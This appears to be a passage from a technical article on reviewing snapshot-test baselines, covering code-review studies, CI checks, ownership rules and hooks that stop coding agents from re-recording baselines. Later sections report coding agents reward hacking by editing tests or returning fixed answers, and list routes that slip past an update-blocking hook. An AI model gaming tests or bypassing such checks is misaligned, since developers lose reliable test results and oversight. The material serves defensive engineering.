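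If the shop does introduce the second discount, the developer has to change 0.9 to 0.81 by hand. The reviewer then sees a change to the pricing rule, which is easier to check against the shop's decision than a new total in a snapshot. A careless developer or a coding agent could make the same edit just to get the test to pass, but they would have to write a wrong rule to do it. Rust's error annotations offer much the same protection.

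This assertion takes the subtotal from the program, so it can miss a wrong subtotal. If the code produced a subtotal of 1,000.00 and a total of 900.00, the assertion would still pass. Asserting that the total is "90.00" would catch this, but it adds a line to edit when the test order changes.

One of the few tests in Cruz's sample that combined a snapshot with an assertion recorded the markup of a button with an icon and checked that the button contained no text element. Cruz calls the assertion redundant because the snapshot reports any change, but likes its clearer failure message. The assertion is redundant only while the baseline is correct, however, and Cruz imagines a case in which the snapshot matches but the asserted value is wrong, most likely because the baseline is wrong.

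### What broad snapshots catch

In its Technology Radar, a regular list of recommendations about tools and techniques, the consultancy Thoughtworks (2020) warned against using snapshots as the primary way of testing. It objected that they check the exact markup a component produces instead of its behaviour, and that they encourage people to delete a failing snapshot and regenerate it. It recommended tests that imitate what users do, though it called the value of snapshots for legacy systems "undeniable". The warning is not in the current Radar, so Thoughtworks may no longer hold this view.

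The best argument for broad snapshots is that an assertion checks only what somebody thought to check. If an edit changed every invoice from euros to dollars, an assertion about the discount rule would still pass, as would an inline snapshot of the total, but a snapshot of the whole invoice would fail. Atomic Object's team valued broad snapshots because a small change in their code could affect many parts of a large record. They kept focused assertions for narrow rules and found that the two worked better together than alone.

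WordPress also admits that its rewritten test covers less than the original, but accepts this because other tests already compare the full content of every core block. Those tests don't need a browser, and 273 of them ran in about 5.7 seconds on the author's machine.

A team can get most of the benefit of snapshot testing from a few broad snapshots. If 40 invoice tests each store the whole invoice, adding a currency field changes 40 baselines. If two store the whole invoice and 38 store only the total, the new field changes two baselines, which a reviewer can read properly. The tests would then miss a fault that affects a field other than the total in only those 38 cases, so the team should choose two invoices that use as many features as possible for the full snapshots.

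### How reviewers treat test files

Reviewers may pay little attention to snapshots, however well developers write them. Spadini, Aniche and colleagues analysed more than 300,000 code reviews from three large open-source projects in *When Testing Meets Code Review* (2018). When a change contained both tests and production code (the program itself), reviewers commented on 43% of the production files but only 29% of the test files. They commented on 48% of the files in changes with only tests, compared with 44% in changes with only production code.

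The researchers found no sign that test files were less prone to defects, so lower risk didn't justify the lower attention. Five of the 12 developers they interviewed said they sometimes don't look at the tests in a review because seeing that there are some is enough.

Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Test Code Review in the Era of GitHub Actions*, repeated the analysis on six GitHub projects and found a smaller gap, with reviewers commenting on 36% of production files and 27% of test files in mixed changes. After the projects adopted GitHub Actions, a service that runs tests automatically, reviewers of pandas and Spark commented on fewer test files, but there was no significant shift across all six projects.

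Comments are an imperfect measure, since a reviewer can read a file carefully and have nothing to say. Neither study counted snapshot files separately, and Spadini and colleagues left out JSON and text files. Still, the two studies' results are a reason to review large baseline updates separately from production code. Reviewers can also read the tests first. In an experiment reported in *Test-Driven Code Review* (Spadini, 2019), developers who did this found more defects in the tests and just as many in the production code, but noticed fewer maintainability problems there.

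A file's position in a long change can also affect whether reviewers find its defects. In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) asked 106 developers to review five files, with one planted defect in the first file and another in the last. For about half of the developers, the researchers swapped the two files. One defect denied some customers a 10% discount they should have received. Of the developers who saw that file first, 61% found the defect, compared with 36% of those who saw it last. Position made no significant difference to how often developers found the other defect, a missing line in the shipping cost calculation. Most participants didn't think that position had affected them.

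Reviewers also give each file less attention when a change is longer. Rahman, Codabux and Roy studied 330,343 pull requests in *Does Order Matter?* (2026) and found that each extra file lowered the odds of a given file receiving a comment by about 8.7%. At that rate, ten extra files would lower the odds by about 60%. But files with more comments were no less likely to need bug fixes later, so a comment doesn't show that somebody checked the file well.

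### When the code host hides the baseline

Sites that host code can make baselines even easier to overlook, because they collapse some files in a diff and show the contents only when the reviewer expands them. Projects on GitHub can mark files as generated in a settings file called `.gitattributes`, and GitHub then hides those files in diffs by default. This line would hide every Jest snapshot file:

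```
*.snap linguist-generated=true
```

GitLab automatically collapses some kinds of generated file in merge requests (its name for pull requests). GitLab's *Collapse diffs of generated files in merge requests* explains that these files are "unlikely to need a review". That is sensible for code that a tool derives from another file, since a reviewer who has approved the original has little reason to read the result. A program generates a baseline too, but the reviewer has to judge whether that output is right.

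GitLab lets a project exempt a type of file from this rule, which for Jest would take one line:

```
*.snap -gitlab-generated
```

Even that may not be enough for large snapshots. According to GitLab's *Changes in merge requests*, the site also collapses files with many changes to improve performance. Long baseline diffs, where a wrong value is already hard to spot, are therefore the most likely to start out hidden. Cashtab's developers changed their settings so that reviewers would see snapshot changes. Other teams could check their own settings by opening an old pull request that changed a baseline.

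### Reviewing 40 changed snapshots

Cruz's two most common recommendations are to use snapshots in code review (13 documents) and to treat snapshot files as code (11). Both are good, but a reviewer with 40 changed snapshots needs more specific advice.

Suppose a developer renames the style class `total` to `amount-due`, tidies the pricing code in the same pull request, and finds that 40 snapshots of web pages fail. In 39 of them, only the class name has changed:

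```
- <span class="total">45.00</span>
+ <span class="amount-due">45.00</span>
```

The difference on the invoice page looks almost the same:

```
- <span class="total">90.00</span>
+ <span class="amount-due">81.00</span>
```

A reviewer who opens ten of the 40 at random has a 25% chance of opening this one, and even then could easily miss the changed number.

The developer should predict the result before looking at any differences. Here, the class name should change on every page that displays a total, and the visible text shouldn't change. Searching the stored snapshots for `class="total"` finds 40, so exactly those 40 should fail. If another snapshot fails, the edit has had a side effect. If one of the 40 still passes, that page may not use the shared code.

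Some reviewers already do something similar. Spadini and colleagues interviewed 12 developers, one of whom first thinks about how he or she would make a change and which files it should touch. Four of the 12 reject a change immediately if the files are very different from what they expected. The researchers point out that nobody knows how much such habits improve reviews.

Next, the developer separates the differences that match the prediction from those that don't. For a simple rename, a computer can do this:

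```
git ls-files '*.snap' | xargs sed -i 's/class="total"/class="amount-due"/g'
npx jest --ci
```

The first command, written here for Linux, replaces the old class name in every stored snapshot, and the second runs the tests without updating anything. 39 snapshots pass, which shows that nothing else on those pages has changed. The invoice page fails, and the developer only has to investigate its one remaining difference, 90.00 against 81.00. This checks all 40 pages more reliably than reviewing them by eye.

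When a change is more than a simple replacement, a script can group snapshots whose added and removed lines are identical, much as Argos groups matching changes in screenshots. A reviewer then reads one example from each group and every ungrouped snapshot.

In this case, the developer discovers that the tidied code applies the discount twice. After the repair, the invoice page matches its edited baseline too, and one explanation covers all 40. If the lower price had been intentional, the pull request would have needed two:

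```
39 baselines: class "total" renamed to "amount-due", no visible text changed.
1 baseline (invoice page): also 90.00 -> 81.00, because returning
customers now get a second 10% off.
```

A reviewer can check both, which they couldn't do if someone had written only "Updated snapshots". They can repeat the search and replace to confirm that no text changed, and ask whoever sets the prices about the new discount.

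### Separate commits

The developer would have found the fault sooner by not mixing the tidying with the rename. Three commits would keep them apart:

| Commit | Code | Baselines | Expected test result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidy the pricing code | Changed | Unchanged | All pass |
| Rename the class | Changed | Unchanged | 40 fail |
| Re-record the baselines | Unchanged | 40 changed | All pass |

Refactoring shouldn't change the program's output, so a refactoring commit shouldn't change any baselines. A script can enforce this rule. Here, the invoice test would have failed straight after the first commit, with 39 other tests still passing. The developer would have known that either the new code was wrong or, less probably, it had corrected an incorrect old baseline.

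Keeping the re-recording in its own commit lets the reviewer read the code without scrolling past 40 snapshots, then go through the snapshots knowing what the code was meant to do. However, the tests fail at the second commit, which is a nuisance for teams that require every commit to pass or that run the tests on old versions to find when a fault appeared. Those teams can put the rename and its re-recorded snapshots in one commit, as LLVM's developers do with a compiler change and its regenerated checks, as long as they leave the tidying out.

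Many teams also combine all the commits in a pull request into one when they merge it. The reviewer still benefits from the separate commits, but people who read the history later see a single large change. If the combined commit message keeps the reason for each group of baselines, they can at least find out why the invoice total changed.

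## Automated checks that block or flag baseline changes

Running snapshot tests in read-only mode in CI doesn't stop a wrong baseline that is committed with the faulty code. Suppose a pull request contains both the accidental double discount and a baseline re-recorded as 81.00. The CI server runs the new code, gets 81.00 and compares it with the 81.00 in the same branch, so the test passes. Jest's `--ci` option makes no difference, because the developer changed the baseline before the CI run started. The server never compares the result with the correct 90.00, which is still on the main branch.

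### Comparing with the target branch's baselines

A stricter check would run the new code against the baselines from the pull request's target branch, usually main. The version below is built from ordinary Git and Jest commands and is not a published tool. Hosted screenshot services such as Argos already do something similar for images, since they normally take their baselines from builds of the main branch.

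For each pull request, the server would:

1. Merge the pull request with the latest target branch, so that other people's recent baseline changes don't show up as differences.
2. Run the tests with the pull request's own baselines, as usual. They have to pass.
3. Replace all the snapshot files with the target branch's versions.
4. Run the tests again in read-only mode and list every difference.
5. Compare that list with the changes the developer has declared in the pull request. Any undeclared difference fails the check, and someone other than the author has to approve the declared ones.

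Steps 3 and 4 take only three commands:

```
git fetch origin main
git restore --source=origin/main -- '*.snap'
npx jest --ci --json --outputFile=differences.json
```

The second command also removes snapshot files that the main branch doesn't have. In the example, the last command now reports 90.00 against 81.00. A developer who ran `jest -u` without reading the result has declared nothing, so the check fails and shows them the number they missed. If the shop really has introduced the second discount, the pull request can say so:

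```
discounted invoice 1: total 90.00 -> 81.00
Reason: returning customers now get a second 10% off
```

One declaration should be able to cover a group of identical changes, such as a renamed style class on 39 pages. Otherwise, developers will soon write a script that declares everything. The check ensures that somebody gave a reason and that a second person had the chance to disagree, but not that the reason is sound.

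A plain `git diff` of the snapshot files would produce almost the same list without a second test run, because the first run has already shown that the new baselines match the new output. The second run leaves out changes that don't affect any comparison, such as a snapshot tool's new file header. But it also misses a baseline that somebody has weakened with a placeholder, since the program still prints 90.00 and the main branch's baseline is still 90.00. A team that has time for the second run should therefore check the diff too.

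Tests that the pull request adds, renames or deletes have no exact counterpart on the main branch:

| Change in the pull request | Result with the main branch's baselines | What the check should do |
|---|---|---|
| New test | Fails for lack of a baseline | Show the whole output for approval as a first recording |
| Renamed test | The new name has no baseline and the old entry is obsolete | Pair the two entries; pass them if the text is identical, otherwise report a changed value |
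| Deleted test | The old entry is obsolete, but Jest doesn't fail | List the entry and ask why the test is gone |

Without the pairing, renaming "discounted invoice" would allow 81.00 to be accepted as a first recording. Skipped tests need a separate count because Jest doesn't treat their entries as obsolete and a skipped test can't detect a difference.

Inline snapshots are harder to check because they sit inside the test files. The server could restore whole test files from the main branch and run the old tests on the new code. That would catch the changed total, but an old test would also fail if the pull request legitimately renamed a function the test calls.

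The check also relies on the main branch being correct. If the main branch already stores the incorrect 81.00, faulty code passes both runs, and whoever repairs the discount has to explain the baseline change. That explanation does give the reviewer a reason not to revert the repair. Finally, the check's configuration has to be stored where the pull request can't change it without approval.

### Path rules, bots and size limits

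Simpler controls respond to the fact that a baseline changed, without running anything. GitHub lets a project assign owners to files by path in a file called `CODEOWNERS`. This line gives all snapshot files to a hypothetical pricing team:

```
*.snap @shop/pricing
```

If the repository also requires approval from code owners, nobody can merge a changed snapshot until someone on that team approves. The main benefit is that the approver may know what the discount should be, which a randomly chosen reviewer may not. But the owner approves the pull request as a whole, so a single approval covers every changed baseline in it, even if there are 40. The rule also misses inline snapshots unless the team owns the test files too. And if a pricing team has to approve every change to menu markup, it will probably stop reading them.

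A bot can add a label such as "baselines changed" or post a comment, but neither prevents anyone from merging. Reviewers learn very little from a label that many of the project's pull requests carry. A comment that lists the old and new values is more useful, particularly on sites that collapse snapshot files, because it puts 90.00 and 81.00 on the page that reviewers open first.

Lint rules, which check source text against conventions, can limit the size of snapshots. The `no-large-snapshots` rule in the ESLint plugin for Jest has a default limit of 50 lines, so it would reject the 252-line slider snapshot. Smaller snapshots are easier to review later, but the rule would still pass a five-line invoice with the wrong total. A developer can also satisfy it by splitting one large snapshot into six smaller ones that together take just as long to read.

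Some teams let a coding agent propose the update. Daniel Vaughan's *Codex CLI for Automated Test Maintenance* describes a workflow that starts Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent, whenever CI fails. The agent is instructed to decide whether each failing test is outdated or the program is wrong. It should update outdated tests, stop and report if the program is wrong, and never edit production code. The workflow then opens a pull request with the result.

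This is safer than TypeScript's server job, which pushes re-recorded baselines without waiting for anyone. The reviewer sees the changed tests separately from the code. However, if the agent wrongly decides that 90.00 is outdated, its pull request changes the expected value to 81.00 and the test passes. The workflow also gives every pull request the same description, that Codex "identified and repaired failing tests", which doesn't tell the reviewer why any particular value was chosen. Vaughan warns that an updated assertion may hide a real regression and that people should always review these pull requests. A better template would require the agent to explain why each expected value changed.

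### Separate commands for checking and accepting

In Jest and in the typical Go test, the same command either checks the baselines or rewrites them, depending on a flag. Projects that use Bazel, a build tool originally from Google, can split the two jobs. VirtusLab's *Golden File Testing (Test-Accept Pattern)* describes a pair of targets, which are named things that Bazel can build or run. For the invoice, the commands might be:

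```
bazel test //billing:invoice_test
bazel run //billing:invoice.accept
```

In Bazel, a build rule generates the current output. The test target takes that output and the stored file as declared inputs, compares them and writes nothing to the repository. The accept target takes the same output and copies it over the stored file if the two differ. Bazel has no built-in accept command, so each project writes the accept target itself or generates it with a macro.

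Running every test in the project can't re-record a baseline by accident, because `bazel test` doesn't start the accept targets. Since `bazel run` starts one target at a time, updating all the baselines at once requires a script or a target written for the purpose. VirtusLab considers the pattern weak for output that contains timestamps, random ordering or machine-specific paths, because the differences then mostly reflect the environment.

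Even with separate test and accept targets, an incorrect baseline can pass CI, because anyone can run the accept target on faulty code and commit the result. But the separation gives re-recording a distinct name, which makes a deliberate update easier to see in a terminal log and to put behind a permission prompt.

### Written rules for coding agents

Most coding agents read an instruction file from the repository, often called `AGENTS.md` or `CLAUDE.md`. Skill files can also instruct agents, and agentops' *Testing Golden Artifacts* is a good example for baselines. It tells agents to treat replacing an expected file as an explicit approval step, with a readable diff and a stated reason. It also forbids CI from updating the files and tells agents to reject blanket updates unless the behaviour change is meant to be global. This is much more careful than tfplan2md's rule, which always allows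 the update script.

How well agents follow such rules seems to depend on the rule. *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, a study presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference, found that agents tend to follow instructions in these files, but that the files didn't help them complete more tasks. In the self-published trials behind Leanpub's *CLAUDE.md Under Test*, Claude Code attempted a command in all 17 runs without a ban on it and in none of the 22 runs with the ban. Compliance was lower in a study by Cai and colleagues, reported in Daniel Vaughan's *The AGENTS.md Evidence-Based Authoring Guide* (2026), where it rose from 49% to 72% after developers revised their rules.

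These results can all be right. An agent can obey "do not run `jest -u`" without understanding anything about invoices, but to obey "check that the new output is correct" it must know the pricing policy. It may believe that it has complied when it has only checked that the output follows from the code.

Vaughan's test-maintenance article also claims that agents comply far more often when hooks enforce a rule, citing OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md*. That page contains no compliance figures, so it doesn't support the claim. It does explain that when Codex starts, it reads instruction files from the top of the project down to the folder it was started in, and stops adding files at 32 KiB by default. Vaughan's example puts the rules about tests in `tests/AGENTS.md`, which an agent started at the top of the repository wouldn't load. In a project with very long instructions, the rule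 about baselines might also not fit within the limit.

### Why a rule on the update command is not enough

Dhuri (2026, *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*) concluded from a small experiment with four agents that a rules file acted only as advice, while a gate in front of a service blocked every forbidden request. For snapshots, the equivalent of that gate would be a permission rule or a hook, which is a script that the agent's software runs before or after the agent uses a tool.

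Daniel Vaughan gives a sample hook that flags snapshot updates. After each shell command runs, the hook searches the command for `updateSnapshot` or `--update`. If it finds either, it prints a warning and a summary of the changed `.snap` files. It can't block the update, which has already happened, and the summary shows which files changed but not the values. It also misses `jest -u`, the shortest and most common form of the command, which contains neither string.

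A stricter version could run before the command and refuse it. In Codex, a script does this by ending with exit code 2, and the agent receives the script's message:

```
if echo "$TOOL_INPUT" | grep -qE -- '--update|[[:space:]]-u([^[:alnum:]]|$)'; then
  echo "Ask the user before re-recording snapshots." >&2
  exit 2
fi
```

This catches `jest -u`, but also blocks `git push -u`, which has nothing to do with snapshots. A team could make the pattern more precise, but no pattern for the update command covers all the ways of changing a baseline:

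| What the agent does | Hook above | Check on the final diff |
|---|---|---|
| Runs `npx jest -u` | Blocks it | Reports the change |
| Runs a project script that calls `jest -u` | Misses it | Reports the change |
| Deletes the `.snap` file and reruns Jest | Misses it | Reports the change |
| Edits the `.snap` file directly | Misses it | Reports the change |
| Runs `cargo insta accept` | Misses it | Reports the change |
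| Raises the screenshot tolerance | Misses it | Reports it only if the check covers configuration files |

An agent can use one of these routes without intending to evade the check. If its first command fails, trying another way to get the same result is ordinary behaviour for a program built to complete tasks. According to Daniel Vaughan, Codex hooks in mid-2026 responded only to shell commands, not to file edits, so a Codex hook couldn't have caught the direct edit.

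A team could instead deny the agent's user account write access to the snapshot folders. For snapshots kept in separate files, that would stop every route in the table except the last. But the agent couldn't make legitimate updates either, so a person would have to run them.

Checking the final diff avoids this trade-off because it doesn't depend on how the file changed. *ContextCov* (2026) describes a tool that turns an instruction file into executable checks. Some monitor the agent's commands as it works, while others examine the whole repository, a Git diff or only the latest uncommitted changes. A rule requiring a stated reason for every changed baseline could become a check of the second kind, much like step 5 above.

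Daniel Vaughan's *ContextCov* (2026) reports that agents met 88.3% of the constraints when the checks gave them feedback, compared with 67.0% when they had only the written instructions and 50.3% when a language model reflected on its own compliance. These results are encouraging, but they cover instructions in general rather than baselines.

The feedback should ask for a reason instead of forbidding the change, since a flat ban could lead an agent to undo a correct repair. The final diff is a better place to decide whether to block a change, but hooks on the update command still give a useful early warning. If an agent stops before a blanket update, nobody has to undo it.

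### Telling legitimate updates from tampering

When a check reports every changed baseline, someone still has to decide which changes are legitimate. *FrogNano* (Kim, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft Research report on a small coding agent, describes an automated reviewer that makes this decision for tests. The team built it to find reward hacking in the agent's attempts at SWE-bench Verified, a set of real repair tasks from Python projects.

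In the first stage, simple rules search the agent's commands and edits for anything suspicious, including changes to test files. The rules selected 546 of 2,499 attempts. In the second stage, a language model receives the description of the problem, the agent's changes and the reference solution, which is the repair that the project's own developers made. It confirmed reward hacking in 31 of the 546 attempts, or 5.7%. (The main text of the paper gives a confirmed rate of 2.5% of all attempts, about twice what these counts imply, so the exact frequency is uncertain.)

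The reviewer's instructions require it to exclude legitimate updates. Before it reports that an agent weakened a test, it must check whether the reference solution makes the new expectation true. In one example, a function that returns the smallest of its arguments used to raise an error when it received none, and the reference solution removed that error. An agent that stopped the test from expecting the error was therefore adapting it to the intended behaviour, as the project's developers had done.

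Under this rule, changing the invoice total in the baseline to 81.00 is legitimate if the reference solution adds the returning-customer discount. If the solution only tidies the code, the total should still be 90.00.

Ordinary projects have no reference solution for a change still under review, so a human or automated reviewer has to rely on the task description and any documentation of the project's prices. Without that information, an automated reviewer can only confirm that 81.00 matches the new code, which the passing test has already shown.

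Even with a reference solution, Kim and colleagues found it hard to classify changes in which an agent replaced an expected value with another that was just as strict and matched its own sincere but different repair. About five of the judgements were borderline in this way, and the researchers note that such a change may be an incorrect fix rather than manipulation. Re-recording 90.00 as 81.00 looks like this kind of change, since the new value is just as precise and the agent may honestly believe that the code is right. A detector of bad intentions could reasonably clear the agent and leave the wrong baseline in place, so teams should check whether the value is correct before they ask why the agent changed it.

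As a further safeguard, the team's test harness (the software that runs and grades the attempts) restores the test files used for grading before it runs them, so an agent gains nothing by editing those. Edits to other test files survive and may hide a regression, so the reviewer's instructions treat them as far more serious. Teams can restore test files this way without a language model, since it is the same idea as restoring the target branch's baselines.

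### Giving the agent a way to report a conflict

An agent with a failing snapshot can usually finish by changing either the code or the baseline. Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, tested what happens when the agent can also report that the test and the task disagree.

The experiment used nine programming problems with faulty tests. Most of the tests accepted only one of several valid answers, and some contained wrong reference data. Eight models from five companies attempted each problem five times under each condition, for 360 attempts per condition. Depending on the condition, agents received a tool for sending a report to a human reviewer, a written policy, both or neither. The report had to include the type of problem, the agent's assessment, what it had tried and what the reviewer should look at. The policy banned changing tests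 or expected values and returning memorised answers.

Gomez counted an attempt as reward hacking if the agent edited the test files or wrote code that returned a fixed answer instead of calculating one:

| Condition | Reward hacking | Fixed answers | Edited tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 23.6% | 50 | 35 |
| Reporting tool only | 15.0% | 32 | 22 |
| Policy only | 9.7% | 12 | 23 |
| Both | 5.3% | 4 | 15 |

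In a fifth condition, a short prompt instruction against reward hacking, without the full policy or the tool, reduced the rate only to 16.9%. The tool and policy together had no detectable effect on cost or on how many problems the agents solved. Agents sent a report and hacked the test in the same attempt in only two of 154 cases.

The combination worked less well against edited tests than against fixed answers. Cases of edited tests fell from 35 to 15 and made up most of the 19 hacking cases that remained. All 19 came from two Gemini models. One of them, Gemini 3.5 Flash, hacked slightly more often with either measure alone than with neither.

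These problems resemble cases where a correct repair fails because the baseline is wrong. In 70 of the 193 attempts that Gomez counted as hacking under the four conditions in the table, the agent edited a test file but also submitted a correct solution. In an ordinary project, some of those edits might have been proper corrections to a bad test. But nobody asked for them, and a person who sees only a passing test can't tell them from improper edits. The agent could instead leave the baseline alone, report that the code now prints 90.00 and that the stored 81.00 contradicts the 10% discount, and ask somebody to confirm the policy.

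The experiment is less informative about the more common danger, where the baseline is correct and the code is faulty. Of the 154 reports, 153 named the actual defect, but every test in the conditions with a reporting tool was faulty. Gomez tested agents on a comparison set of sound tests, but only without the tool or the policy, so we don't know how often agents would blame a sound test for their own mistakes. If they often did, people would have many more false alarms to read.

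The evidence is also limited because it comes from only nine problems from one source, and the wording differed somewhat between conditions. The instructions told agents that reporting is always preferable to gaming the tests, so the effect may come partly from that advice rather than the tool. Still, a reporting tool is easy to add and, unlike the Qwen Team's monitor, requires no retraining. It is worth trying alongside a check on the final diff, which would catch an agent that re-records the baseline without reporting anything.

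### What the flags cost

An earlier study that Fujita and colleagues cite found that 8.2% of commits update snapshot files. At that rate, a check that flags every such commit would raise 82 flags per 1,000 commits. Reviewing them at five minutes each would take almost seven hours, and if one flagged commit in 100 contains a wrong baseline, the team would find fewer than one on average. People may well conclude that the check is a formality.

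Flags would be even more common per pull request than per commit. If each pull request contains five commits and updates are spread evenly, about 35% of pull requests will include at least one update (1 − 0.918⁵). Updates probably cluster, so the real share should be lower, but reviewers would still quickly stop noticing a label that appeared on every fourth or fifth pull request.

Flagging every changed test file would cover inline snapshots but add more flags. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) found that 23% of commits by coding agents added or modified test files, compared with 13% of other commits. At that rate, the check would flag 230 of every 1,000 agent commits, many for new tests that contain no snapshots.

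A team can reduce the number of interruptions by handling each kind of change differently. A changed baseline should block a pull request described as a refactoring. A change to a price or a permission could require approval from someone who knows the rule. If a search and replace reproduces a group of changes exactly, as in the renamed style class, the server can verify the group and report it in one line. Suppose 45 of the 82 flagged commits contain only changes that a script can verify, and 30 more contain declared feature changes that reviewers handle in the usual way. Reviewers would then be interrupted for only the remaining seven commits, which are few enough to read properly.

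These filters can also let defects through. Adding a currency field is a good reason for a pull request to change 40 invoices, but a check that accepts this reason for the whole pull request would also accept a wrong total in one of them. The server should therefore compare each difference with the declared change, so that declaring a new field doesn't also permit a changed total.

Kim and colleagues handled a similar problem by passing the first stage's many false alarms to a language model. Doing the same for baselines would save people's time, but most of the models in Cuadron and Gupta's experiment were poor at rejecting faulty code. An automated reviewer is therefore probably safer for grouping and ordering flags than for dismissing them. The team can count how many flags led someone to correct the code or the baseline. If one kind of flag has led to no corrections after a few hundred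 careful readings, the team can move it to a summary that nobody has to approve. The count is informative about the baselines only if people have been reading those flags.
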